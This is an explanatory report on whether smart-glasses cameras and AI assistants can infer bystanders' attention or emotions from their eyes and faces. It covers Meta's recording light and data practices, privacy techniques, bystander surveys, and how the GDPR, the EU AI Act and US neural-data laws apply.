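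Both systems read faces, and nothing in the accounts of them suggests that they inferred emotion from pupils or fixations. Reading expressions is easy to confuse with eye tracking because both use a camera pointed at someone's head, but they have different weaknesses. Expression-reading software relies largely on the mouth, the brows and the skin around the eyes, which are large enough for an ordinary station camera to record, but people can fake a smile or hide a frown. People have almost no control over their pupils, though a standard station camera can't measure them well enough.

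Audience-measurement software, sold by companies such as Quividi, comes closer to measuring where people look. It counts how many faces turn towards an advertising screen and for how long. It estimates the attention of people who haven't agreed to this, but mainly from the direction of their heads. That may be enough to compare two posters, because errors about individuals partly cancel out over thousands of passers-by, but it doesn't show whether any one person noticed the advertisement.

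### Cameras that face the wearer, cameras that face everyone else

Smart glasses can have inward cameras that film the wearer's eyes from a few centimetres away and outward cameras that film whatever the wearer is facing, including bystanders.

Meta's Aria glasses, which the company lends to researchers but does not sell to the public, have both eye tracking and outward-facing cameras. The second generation, which Meta described in 2025, measures where each of the wearer's eyes points, when the wearer blinks and how wide the pupils are, and a sensor in the nose pad measures heart rate. This equipment is close to what researchers used in the better experiments on mental effort. The wearer has chosen to use the glasses, but the outward cameras also film bystanders who made no such choice. Meta has developed software called EgoBlur to blur faces and licence plates in the recordings.

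The cameras on smart glasses on sale mainly face outwards. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve current models, eight of which have a 12-megapixel outward camera like the Ray-Ban Meta's. The pixel limits worked out for that camera therefore apply roughly to most of the market, although lenses and fields of view differ.

No maker of these glasses is known to advertise a function that estimates a bystander's attention or emotion. An owner of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, writing for Carleton University, found that the assistant would describe buildings, translate signs and guess a dog's breed. When a person appeared in view, it replied that it was not allowed to say anything about people. This is one owner's experience with one version of the software, but it suggests that Meta deliberately blocked such answers.

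A block in Meta's assistant does not stop a wearer from using another program. Biometric Update's *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta's privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* recounts how, in 2024, two Harvard students sent live images from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face-search service and got back strangers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Someone could send the same images to a vision-language model and ask whether the person looks bored. The model might well produce an answer, based on the person's expression, head direction and surroundings.

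Identifying people is also a more developed product idea than reading their emotions. Yuan and colleagues mention glasses that recognise faces and create virtual contact cards. Meta has reportedly worked on a feature called NameTag that would identify people the wearer sees. Its companion app also contained dormant face-recognition code, which the company removed after journalists found it. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a guide for shop staff, states that the Ray-Ban and Oakley models have no facial recognition.

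### When the recording light stays off

A small white light on the front of Meta's glasses blinks when the wearer takes a photo or records a video. In the summer of 2026, the company updated the glasses to disable the camera if someone tampers with or destroys the light. Meta (2026) says in its FAQ that the light signals capture "for your gallery", meaning pictures the wearer can keep. The light may not come on when the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view.

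Meta had set out this policy a year earlier in *Bystander Privacy* (2025), which separates two uses of the camera. In "active capture", the wearer takes photos or videos to keep, or streams them, and the light comes on. With "AI features", the wearer asks the assistant for help, such as translating a parking sign, and the light can stay off. The exception is the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, whose light is designed to come on for every use of the camera.

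Meta argues that people stop noticing a signal they see constantly, so if the light blinked during every question to the assistant, bystanders might ignore it when someone was filming them. It adds that a bystander has more reason to worry about a photo the wearer may share than about a translated menu. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on what happens to the images from AI features, because bystanders no longer get any signal that those features are using the camera.

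In the 2025 paper, Meta promised to take steps "like removing key identifiable information". Its current page, *Privacy, built in every pair*, says more specifically that the system automatically blurs faces and licence plates and does not save the images to the wearer's gallery. That promise doesn't settle how long Meta keeps the images or who else sees them.

The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* describes an investigation by two Swedish newspapers into footage from Meta's AI glasses. Workers at a contractor in Nairobi labelled images and videos to train Meta's AI, and reported seeing people undressing and having sex, as well as bank cards. Blurring was supposed to hide faces, but the workers said that some remained visible, and a former Meta employee said the algorithm sometimes missed them, especially in difficult light. Gioino's *Meta promised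 it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (2026) describes a case in which glasses left on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never agreed to it. Meta replied that contractors sometimes review what people share with its AI, and that it first filters the data to protect privacy.

Even shop staff may find the light hard to explain. According to the Sunglass Hut guide for staff, it stays on throughout a "live AI" session, in which the assistant watches continuously. Meta's 2025 paper does not list which AI features run with the light off, so the guide may describe an exception or an older arrangement. A bystander who sees no light can't tell whether the camera is off or the wearer has just asked the assistant a question.

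Even when the light works as intended, some people don't know what the blinking means or can't see it well in daylight, according to critics cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (2026). Outlook Business' *Meta AI glasses update targets covert recording* reports that a further update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light after recording starts. Meta's 2025 paper had already described protection against covering the light during capture, so the earlier version presumably didn't fully prevent this.

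Meta may extend the use of the camera without the light. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the company was testing glasses with a function called "super sensing". According to UploadVR's *Meta Still Internally Debating Privacy Of Always-On AI Glasses*, the camera takes a picture every few seconds, microphones record continuously, and an AI model analyses both and uploads its analysis to Meta as text. The plan at the time was to leave the light off, because the system would not store the images or show them to the wearer. Meta had not made a final decision and declined to comment on prototypes.

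Pictures taken every few seconds are too infrequent to measure a bystander's blink rate, fixations or pupil response, which all happen within seconds or less, but they can record an expression or the direction of a head. If the model then wrote that a colleague looked upset, that judgement would remain after the picture was deleted, and nobody could check it against the picture.

### Which safeguards protect the bystander

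Much of the technical work on gaze privacy protects the person wearing the tracker. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (Ozdel, Nader and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that add random noise to gaze data or reduce its detail in space and time, to make it harder to recognise whose it is.

Differential privacy is a stricter way of adding noise, with a limit that one can calculate. For any possible result, and any two sets of data that differ only in one person's record,

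P(result | first set) ≤ e^ε × P(result | second set)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. The ratio of the two probabilities is a Bayes factor, so ε limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from the result. With ε = 1 the factor is at most 2.7, which counts as weak evidence by the convention Poldrack cites, and with ε = 3 it can reach 20.

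This is hard to achieve with gaze data because a tracker produces many measurements, each closely related to the last. If a device released ten results about the same person, each with ε = 1, the guaranteed limit would rise to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to give real protection. Ozdel and colleagues note that related measurements weaken differential privacy, and that other researchers have adapted the noise to account for this.

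Their own method uses encryption to let two laboratories compute how similar two people's gaze paths are without showing each other the paths. The laboratories learn only the final score. On three datasets, the results closely matched those from unencrypted data. The protection assumes that both sides follow the agreed procedure, even if they are curious about the data.

These methods do almost nothing for bystanders, because they protect gaze recordings and the outward-facing camera records a bystander's face. A company could add noise to its estimates of where a bystander was looking, but it would have to choose to do so for someone who is not its customer and has no settings to change.

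Processing on the device protects drivers and wearers more than bystanders. It keeps a driver's or wearer's eye data away from the company, as the EU requires for distraction warnings. For a bystander, it would reduce the risk that contractors or hackers see the picture, but the wearer would still get the assistant's answer. The assistant's most powerful functions are also difficult to run on the device. Yuan and colleagues conclude that large vision-language models still need more computing power than the glasses have, so the glasses have to send that work to distant servers. Tracking the wearer's gaze takes much less computing, and the Aria glasses do it on the device.

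Face blurring is the most direct safeguard for bystanders. Blurring a face before the AI model receives the picture hides the person's eyes and expression as well as their identity, leaving the model only posture, clothing and head direction. Meta does not specify on its page that the blurring happens before the model receives the picture. The blurring also covers questions for the assistant but not photos taken for the gallery, which the wearer can upload unblurred to any other AI service.

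Steil, Koelle and colleagues (2019), in *PrivacEye*, built a head-mounted eye tracker that closes a small lid over its outward camera in sensitive situations, so the camera can't film. Software recognises these situations from the camera's view and the wearer's eye movements. Once the lid is closed, the software checks the eye movements alone for signs that the situation has passed. Bystanders can see the lid, and earlier research had found that people trust a physical cover more than an indicator light.

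To protect bystanders in this way, the device has to analyse its wearer's eyes continuously, including their pupils and blinks, over 30-second windows. It was trained to recognise sensitive scenes using ratings from 17 students, who watched about 70 hours of their own recordings and rated how appropriate a camera was in each scene, but the people they had filmed gave no ratings.

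## Consent: what bystanders say and what the law requires

PrivacEye's developers asked wearers which scenes were sensitive, and most surveys about eye data have also questioned the people who would own the device. Researchers have asked bystanders mainly about being filmed, rather than about having software judge their mood or attention. European law also has separate rules for images of people and for inferring emotions from them.

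### What device users say about eye data

Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues surveyed people in the United States and Germany about augmented reality, which adds digital information to a view of the real world, for *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025). They recruited 525 people in each country through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and analysed 504 American and 511 German responses.

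The respondents answered as users of a device. The researchers chose eleven attributes that earlier studies had linked to eye movements, including alertness, cognitive load, stress, depression, sexual preference and identity. For each one, they asked how people would feel if an assistant app could determine it, then share and store the data. People answered on a five-point scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable", once for glasses and once for a smartphone. The recipient, the storage time and the description of the app varied at random.

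For most attributes, comfort rarely reached the neutral midpoint. People were less comfortable with an app that could determine their sexual preference or identity than with one that could determine their alertness or stress. They were also less comfortable when friends, colleagues, company employees or the public could see the data than when it stayed on the device. They were more comfortable when the app was described as useful. For example, the useful version of one app suggested a pause when the user was overloaded, while the unhelpful version tried to keep the user's mental load as high as possible.

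German respondents were more concerned than American respondents about eight of the eleven attributes. The American sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity, but the German one did not. The average age was 30 in the German sample and 44 in the American one. The researchers adjusted for age, but young Germans who take paid surveys may still differ from other Germans in ways the adjustment misses.

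People in earlier surveys had seemed fairly relaxed about eye tracking. Bozkir and colleagues suspected that they did not know what it might reveal, so their own survey named the possible inferences. Their suspicion is plausible, but the survey had no comparison group without this information, so it cannot show that knowledge caused the discomfort.

Each question also assumed that the app worked, so respondents were reacting to a device that could determine depression or sexual preference. Classifiers of eye data cannot reliably do this for one person. The researchers recommend that companies explain how likely an inference is, not merely that it is possible.

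One scenario did involve another person's mind. In the supposedly helpful version of the question on sexual preference, the app gave an opinion on whether someone the user liked found the user attractive. In a preliminary test with 45 Americans and 48 Germans, ratings of the scenarios for this attribute leaned towards harmful. But the main survey asked about the user's own preference, so it did not measure how people would feel about being the person the app assessed.

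Few respondents brought up bystanders unprompted. When the researchers asked what else about the glasses would make people uncomfortable, 16 Americans (3 percent) and 42 Germans (8 percent) mentioned bystanders or their surroundings.

### What bystanders say about cameras

In an early field study of bystanders, published in 2014, Tamara Denning and colleagues sat in cafés with a mock-up of augmented reality glasses and interviewed 31 people nearby. Most were indifferent or negative. Many said their view would depend on what they were doing at the time, and they were interested in being asked permission before being recorded.

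*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared bystanders and wearers directly. In mainland China, 293 people answered as bystanders and 232 as wearers, although fewer than a quarter of the wearer group had used such glasses. The researchers recruited bystanders through university mailing lists and wearers through brand communities and enthusiast groups. More than 80 percent of participants had a degree. Everyone first saw pictures of the products and an explanation of the recording light, then considered six scenes: a street, a shopping centre, a meeting, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

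Bystanders rated their privacy concern at 5.1 on average on a seven-point scale, while wearers rated their concern about affecting bystanders at 4.6. Wearers considered recording reasonable in every scene, including among strangers in a gym, where bystanders were most worried. The most consistent disagreements were over sharing the footage and asking for consent beforehand, which bystanders wanted more than wearers were willing to do.

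Depending on the scene, 52 to 80 percent of bystanders said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent said they would ask the wearer to stop. In most scenes 10 to 15 percent would simply accept the recording, but in the work meeting 35 percent would, perhaps because it is harder to object to a colleague or a boss. These are people's predictions of their own behaviour, and they assume that the person has noticed the camera.

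Only 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers thought the recording light was sufficient, even though the researchers had just told them what it meant. Without that explanation, people may miss the signal. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by the German organisation HateAid in which 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. HateAid has an interest in the result because it has filed a criminal complaint over Meta's glasses, but the finding is consistent with the Chinese one.

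Neither survey measured how many people notice the light on a real street. Gao and colleagues point out the same gap in an interview study of wearers, which collected wearers' accounts of bystanders but did not measure how often bystanders detected a recording.

In *The connected gaze*, the sociologist Yann Bruna reports on longer interviews with 22 people in 2026, seven of whom used smart glasses. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, commissioned the work after a proposal from the French authority. Bruna found the 15 non-users through personal contacts and deliberately included rural people and people with less education or cultural advantage.

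Some non-users resisted the glasses but also regretted not having a pair when they wanted evidence of something. Bruna also found that people differ greatly in how well they understand and control the glasses, which gives some wearers power over those they film. The report covers 22 participants, so it can show the range of attitudes but not how common each one is.

Bruna and the other researchers who questioned bystanders asked about recording, and Wang and colleagues also asked about AI analysis in general. Only Bozkir and colleagues told participants what eye data may show, and they questioned them as users rather than bystanders. A survey of bystanders who knew both what software might infer from their eyes and how often it would be wrong would address the question more directly, but none of these studies included one.

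### Why consent fails for a bystander

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If a man on a train asks his smart glasses whether the woman opposite looks worried, her consent would be informed only if she knew that the camera was on, that a company was analysing the picture, and that the analysis concerned her state of mind.

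She is unlikely to know any of this. In a joint compendium, the data protection authorities of the G7 countries (G7 DPAs, 2026) describe the new designs as "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses". The recording light on Meta's glasses can stay off while the assistant analyses a scene. Even if it always came on, it would show only that the camera was working. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, therefore warns in its *Smart glasses* guidance that an indicator light alone does not meet the duty to inform people.

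The other conditions are not met either. Even if she is happy to appear in the background of a holiday photo, she has not specifically agreed to have her mood assessed. If the only way to refuse is to leave the carriage, her choice is no freer than that of ViaQuatro's passengers in São Paulo. Staying in her seat does not unambiguously signal agreement.

The wearer could ask her first, but a proper explanation would take much longer than the second needed to ask the AI about her expression. The Board considers consent given after a recording legally invalid, according to SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026).

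Even with better notice, bystanders would have limited control over the signals from their eyes. People can refuse to answer a question, but they cannot choose to keep their pupils still. Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025), in *REFLECTing SPERET*, give people's limited control over their eye movements as one reason eye tracking raises ethical concerns. A person can look elsewhere, but doing so all the time would mean giving up normal behaviour. The only practical ways to withhold the signal are to turn away, cover the eyes or leave, and all of them require knowing about the camera.

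Wearers also have little control over their pupils, so their consent is imperfect too. But they can read the settings, turn off eye tracking or take off the glasses. A bystander's most practical defence is sunglasses, which they would have to put on before the camera appeared.

People read each other's faces without permission, including signs nobody can fully control, such as a blush, but machine inference differs in two ways. A person can see a fellow passenger looking at her and can look back, frown or explain herself. A company can also store its software's judgement, send it elsewhere or repeat it for thousands of people. These differences justify strict rules for stored or large-scale inference. They are a weaker argument for such rules when only the wearer hears a single guess and the company deletes it at once, though even then the picture has usually travelled to a company's server.

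Engineers have proposed ways for bystanders to refuse filming automatically, such as a visible marker, a hand gesture or a wireless signal from a phone. In their second study, Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs, each a researcher and an experienced user of smart glasses, to assess twelve privacy technologies. The consent tools let bystanders express a choice but left them responsible for protecting themselves. A marker works only if the bystander expects to meet a camera and every manufacturer honors the marker. The camera must also film the person to detect the marker.

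### Who is responsible under European data protection law

The GDPR allows grounds other than consent for using personal data, so a use can be legal even when consent fails. It still matters who has to find another ground. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out its view in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October. The statement is preliminary and does not bind any company (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers to meet GDPR*), but it shows how the national authorities that enforce the GDPR are likely to interpret the law.

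The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity. The EDPB accepts that this exemption covers a wearer who shares a picture only with a friend or relative, or who uses the glasses for private translation. A wearer who posts the picture on a public account, or uses the glasses for work or politics, has to comply with the GDPR.

The Board says the exemption should be read narrowly and cites a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The court decided that František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, was not engaged in a purely household activity when his security camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. A wearer's camera films public space all the time, so it is not obvious how a wearer on holiday differs from the homeowner, and the Board leaves that to a case-by-case assessment.

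The exemption may cover the man on the train, but it does not cover the company that analyses the woman's face for him. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The Board considers that an AI provider can be a controller when it analyses a camera image with other people in it to answer the wearer's question.

As a controller, the company "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in the picture. Otherwise, a company could tell wearers in its terms of use to warn everyone around them, then blame the wearers if they didn't. The Board still says that wearers should respect others' privacy and dignity, and that it is important to tell people explicitly about the glasses.

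The company also needs a legal basis for the analysis. A contract with the wearer does not provide one, because the woman is not a party to it. The Board considers valid consent from non-users difficult to obtain. That leaves "legitimate interest", under which the company must show that the rights and interests of the person concerned do not outweigh its own interest. Rijo reports that the Board thinks this would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training. The Board applies the same reasoning to commercial uses beyond the service the wearer requested, partly because bystanders would not expect them.

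The statement does not settle whether a company may estimate a stranger's mood on request. Doing so would probably be harder to justify than translating a menu with a waiter in the background. The woman would not expect the analysis, gains nothing from it, and may be harmed if it is wrong.

Her data would not automatically get the GDPR's strongest protection either, which covers special categories such as health data. Biometric data belong to these categories only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely, and judging a mood does not require identifying the person. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority acted against Budapest Bank for using software to detect emotion in recorded customer calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing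 emotions. Ordinary protection can therefore be enough to stop emotion analysis when an authority investigates.

The EDPB suggests informing bystanders through bright lights, sounds, spoken commands, privacy-friendly phone notifications and distinctive designs. These would help people notice a camera, but most would not reveal that the software was assessing attention or emotion. A spoken command might, if the wearer had to ask for the assessment aloud.

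On 19 November 2026, after examining six models, the Dutch data protection authority advised consumers to hold off on buying camera glasses for general use. A week later, Dutch campaign groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses and to bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December.

### Proposed changes on training AI

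While the Board warns about AI training, EU governments want to make it easier. Proposed changes to the GDPR, which are not yet law, would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI. The European Commission's proposal paired this with an unconditional right to object, so a person could have refused without giving a reason. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that removes this right and refers instead to the GDPR's existing right to object, under which a company can sometimes continue despite the objection.

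Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, told Soares that the Council's version would give people less control, because they would have to justify their objections while companies went on training. Either version would offer most bystanders little, because to object they have to know that a recording exists and which company holds it. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, HateAid's managing director, calls this the first hurdle.

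Even if the law formally recognised this legal basis, a company might still be unable to justify training on a particular stranger's face. The Commission's proposal kept the balancing test, under which a person's interests can outweigh the company's, and the Board's doubts about bystanders concern that test.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, lists eye tracking among its examples of behavioural biometrics, along with gait, voice and heartbeat. Eye data can therefore fall under the Act even if nobody uses it to identify the person. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes some doubt about this,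 because an introductory passage of the Act ties its concept of biometric data to the narrower one in the GDPR.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly, to include shops, cars and job interviews, so the ban covers a recruiter whose glasses rate an applicant's nervousness. The ban protects workers and students, who depend on the people assessing them, so it does not cover a shop assistant whose glasses rate a customer's mood. An EU station operator could analyse passengers' emotions without breaking the ban, as long as the system did not also track staff.

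Systems outside the ban still count as high-risk, so their makers will have to assess risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight, among other duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

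The Act also requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). The duty to mark AI-generated content was delayed, but the *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* guide from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that this delay does not apply to the other transparency duties. An operator using a system like Network Rail's in the EU today would therefore have to tell passengers about it, but would not have to ask their permission.

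The duty to inform people about emotion recognition falls on the system's user, or "deployer", but the AI Act's definition of that word leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The man wearing smart glasses on the train therefore has no duty under the Act to tell the woman anything. The company that runs the assistant may still have to inform her under the GDPR, on the Board's reading.

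A general assistant may also fall outside the high-risk rules, which depend on what the maker intends the system to do. A vision-language model that can comment on a face is not necessarily intended for emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it similarly unclear whether the workplace ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber.

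### Does attention count as an emotion?

Much of what researchers infer from the eyes is not an emotion in the everyday sense. But under the Commission's guidelines, "emotion" should be read broadly, and some of their examples concern eye tracking directly. The table applies the guidelines to workplaces and schools, where the ban depends on whether the inferred state counts as an emotion.

| What the software infers | Does it count? | Reason |
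|---|---|---|
| Where a student looks during an online exam | No | The guidelines allow tracking of fixations and eye movements to detect cheating |
| Emotional arousal or anxiety during the exam | Yes | The guidelines place this use of the same software under the ban |
| Students' interest and attention | Apparently yes | The guidelines list it among the banned uses |
| Stress at work | Apparently yes | The guidelines refuse a health or safety exception for general stress monitoring |
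| A driver's fatigue | No | The Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Cognitive load | Unclear | The examples do not mention it |
| What someone is about to do | Unclear | The Act's definition includes "intentions" but does not explain the word |

The exam example puts the legal line between measuring gaze and inferring emotion. Software may report that a student looked at the lower left of the screen for eight seconds, but the ban would apply if it used the same recording to report that the student was anxious during that time. This fits the evidence fairly well, since a camera can measure gaze direction, but inferring anxiety often fails.

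The example about attention is ambiguous. The banned use is an "emotion recognition" system that infers students' interest and attention. This could mean that attention counts as an emotion, or that the ban applies only if the system infers attention from emotions, for instance by treating a bored expression as inattention. On the second reading, software that inferred attention only from gaze direction might be legal in a classroom.

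The first reading protects students better and fits the Commission's instruction that companies should not escape the ban by renaming emotions as attitudes. It probably doesn't conflict with the EU law requiring distraction warnings in lorries, even though lorries are workplaces, because the mandatory system times how long the driver's eyes stay in a low zone and does not have to infer anything about the driver's mind. A manufacturer that added a warning for mental distraction could rely on the exception for safety, which covers the protection of life and health.

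Cognitive load is harder to classify. A company could argue that, like fatigue, it describes how much capacity a worker has left, not how the worker feels. But the Act lists fatigue as a physical state, while mental effort is a state of mind and close to stress, which the Commission seems to count as an emotion. Pupils widen with both effort and emotional arousal, so software that claimed to measure an office worker's load could be detecting anxiety. If the classification depended on the product's name, a company could make the same measurement legal by renaming it.

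Shoppers' gaze often shows which item they are about to choose, and predicting that choice could count as inferring an intention. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the text of the ban mentions only emotions, and that the guidelines never explain how the two differ.

Only the EU's courts can give a binding answer on whether attention counts as an emotion under the AI Act. If it does not, a company that uses a billboard to measure how long passers-by look at it has no duty under the Act's emotion rules to tell them, although the GDPR may still require it to.

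### Neural data in UNESCO's recommendation and US state laws

Outside the EU, lawmakers have addressed mental privacy mainly in rules about brain sensors. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which covers data about the nervous system and also non-neural data from which someone could infer a mental state. Eye-tracking data used to estimate effort or emotion falls into the second category, even if the estimate is inaccurate. However, the recommendation does not bind governments, and a bystander cannot sue a company under it.

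By the end of 2025, four US states had passed laws that protect neural data, and their definitions are narrower.

Colorado's 2024 law covers information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system. The nerves that move the iris belong to the peripheral nervous system, so a lawyer could argue that pupil size qualifies. But Colorado protects such data as sensitive only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. A system that judged a stranger's mood without trying to identify them would probably fall outside the definition.

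California's law also mentions the peripheral nervous system, but it excludes data that a company infers from non-neural information. A video of someone's eyes is non-neural information in the ordinary sense, so the law would almost certainly exclude an estimate of mental load based on it. Montana's law explicitly excludes pupil dilation, which it lists among the physical effects of neural activity. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord).

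Under these definitions, a company that estimated workload from a brain-sensing headband would handle neural data, while one that made the same estimate from a camera mostly would not. People normally know when they are wearing a headband, but a company can use a camera on strangers without their knowledge. Some states' general privacy or biometric laws may still apply to the image, but they were not written for guesses about a person's state of mind.

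### A wider category of mental-state data

In *Beyond neural data* (2024), Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany propose a category of "cognitive biometric data", which would include data from the brain and other parts of the body if someone could use it to infer mental states. They argue that people care about what others learn or claim to know about their minds, not about which sensor supplied the data.

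The research on eyes partly supports this. In Touati and Fekete's stress test, brain and body sensors added almost nothing to the eye tracker's accuracy. This suggests that a developer can often replace one sensor with another, and that a law limited to brain sensors would push developers towards cameras. The result does not show that eyes reveal stress as well as brain signals do, because the classifier had mostly recognised the task rather than the stress.

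The main objection is that the category has no natural boundary. Typing speed, shopping habits, tone of voice and word choice can all support guesses about someone's mind. If data counted as sensitive whenever such a guess was possible, nearly all data about people would need special treatment, including every photograph with a visible face. Companies could not follow the rules, and authorities would have less time for serious cases.

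Lawmakers could avoid much of this by regulating how data is used instead of the data itself. The stricter rules would then apply only when a company infers a mental state or sells a product that claims to do so. A holiday photo, for example, would not fall under them unless someone ran emotion software on it. The AI Act already works roughly this way, so it can allow gaze tracking in an exam but forbid inferring anxiety from the same recording. The weakness is that such rules are hard to enforce, because an outsider can see a camera but not what the software does with the picture.

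A second objection is that the inferences are inaccurate, so treating a guess based on a stranger's pupils as a breach of "mental privacy" could make employers or police more likely to believe it. Rules against misleading claims might then be a better remedy than privacy rules. But consumer law protects the buyer of a product from false claims, and the bystander never bought it. A wrong inference can still lead to a lost job or a police stop, and people may change their behaviour simply because they think a system is judging them. The EDPB warns that fear of being recorded could make people suppress spontaneity, an effect that does not depend on whether the software works.

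Strict rules could also block useful systems that rely on signals from the eyes, such as drowsiness warnings, medical tests of pupil responses and aids for people who cannot speak. Exceptions for health and safety, like those in the AI Act, can protect these uses, but companies will be tempted to stretch them. The Commission tries to prevent this by limiting the safety exception to protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud would not justify reading employees' emotions.

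The wider category's effect on bystanders depends largely on what it would require. Privacy laws often require consent for the use of sensitive data, but a stranger on a train can't meaningfully give it. Applied strictly, a consent rule would effectively ban inferring strangers' mental states, apart from any exceptions in the law. Lawmakers who want that result could ban the practice explicitly, as the EU did for workplaces and schools. Those who don't need to set duties that companies can meet without the bystander's help, such as blurring faces before analysis, refusing questions about strangers' feelings and deleting the images at once.
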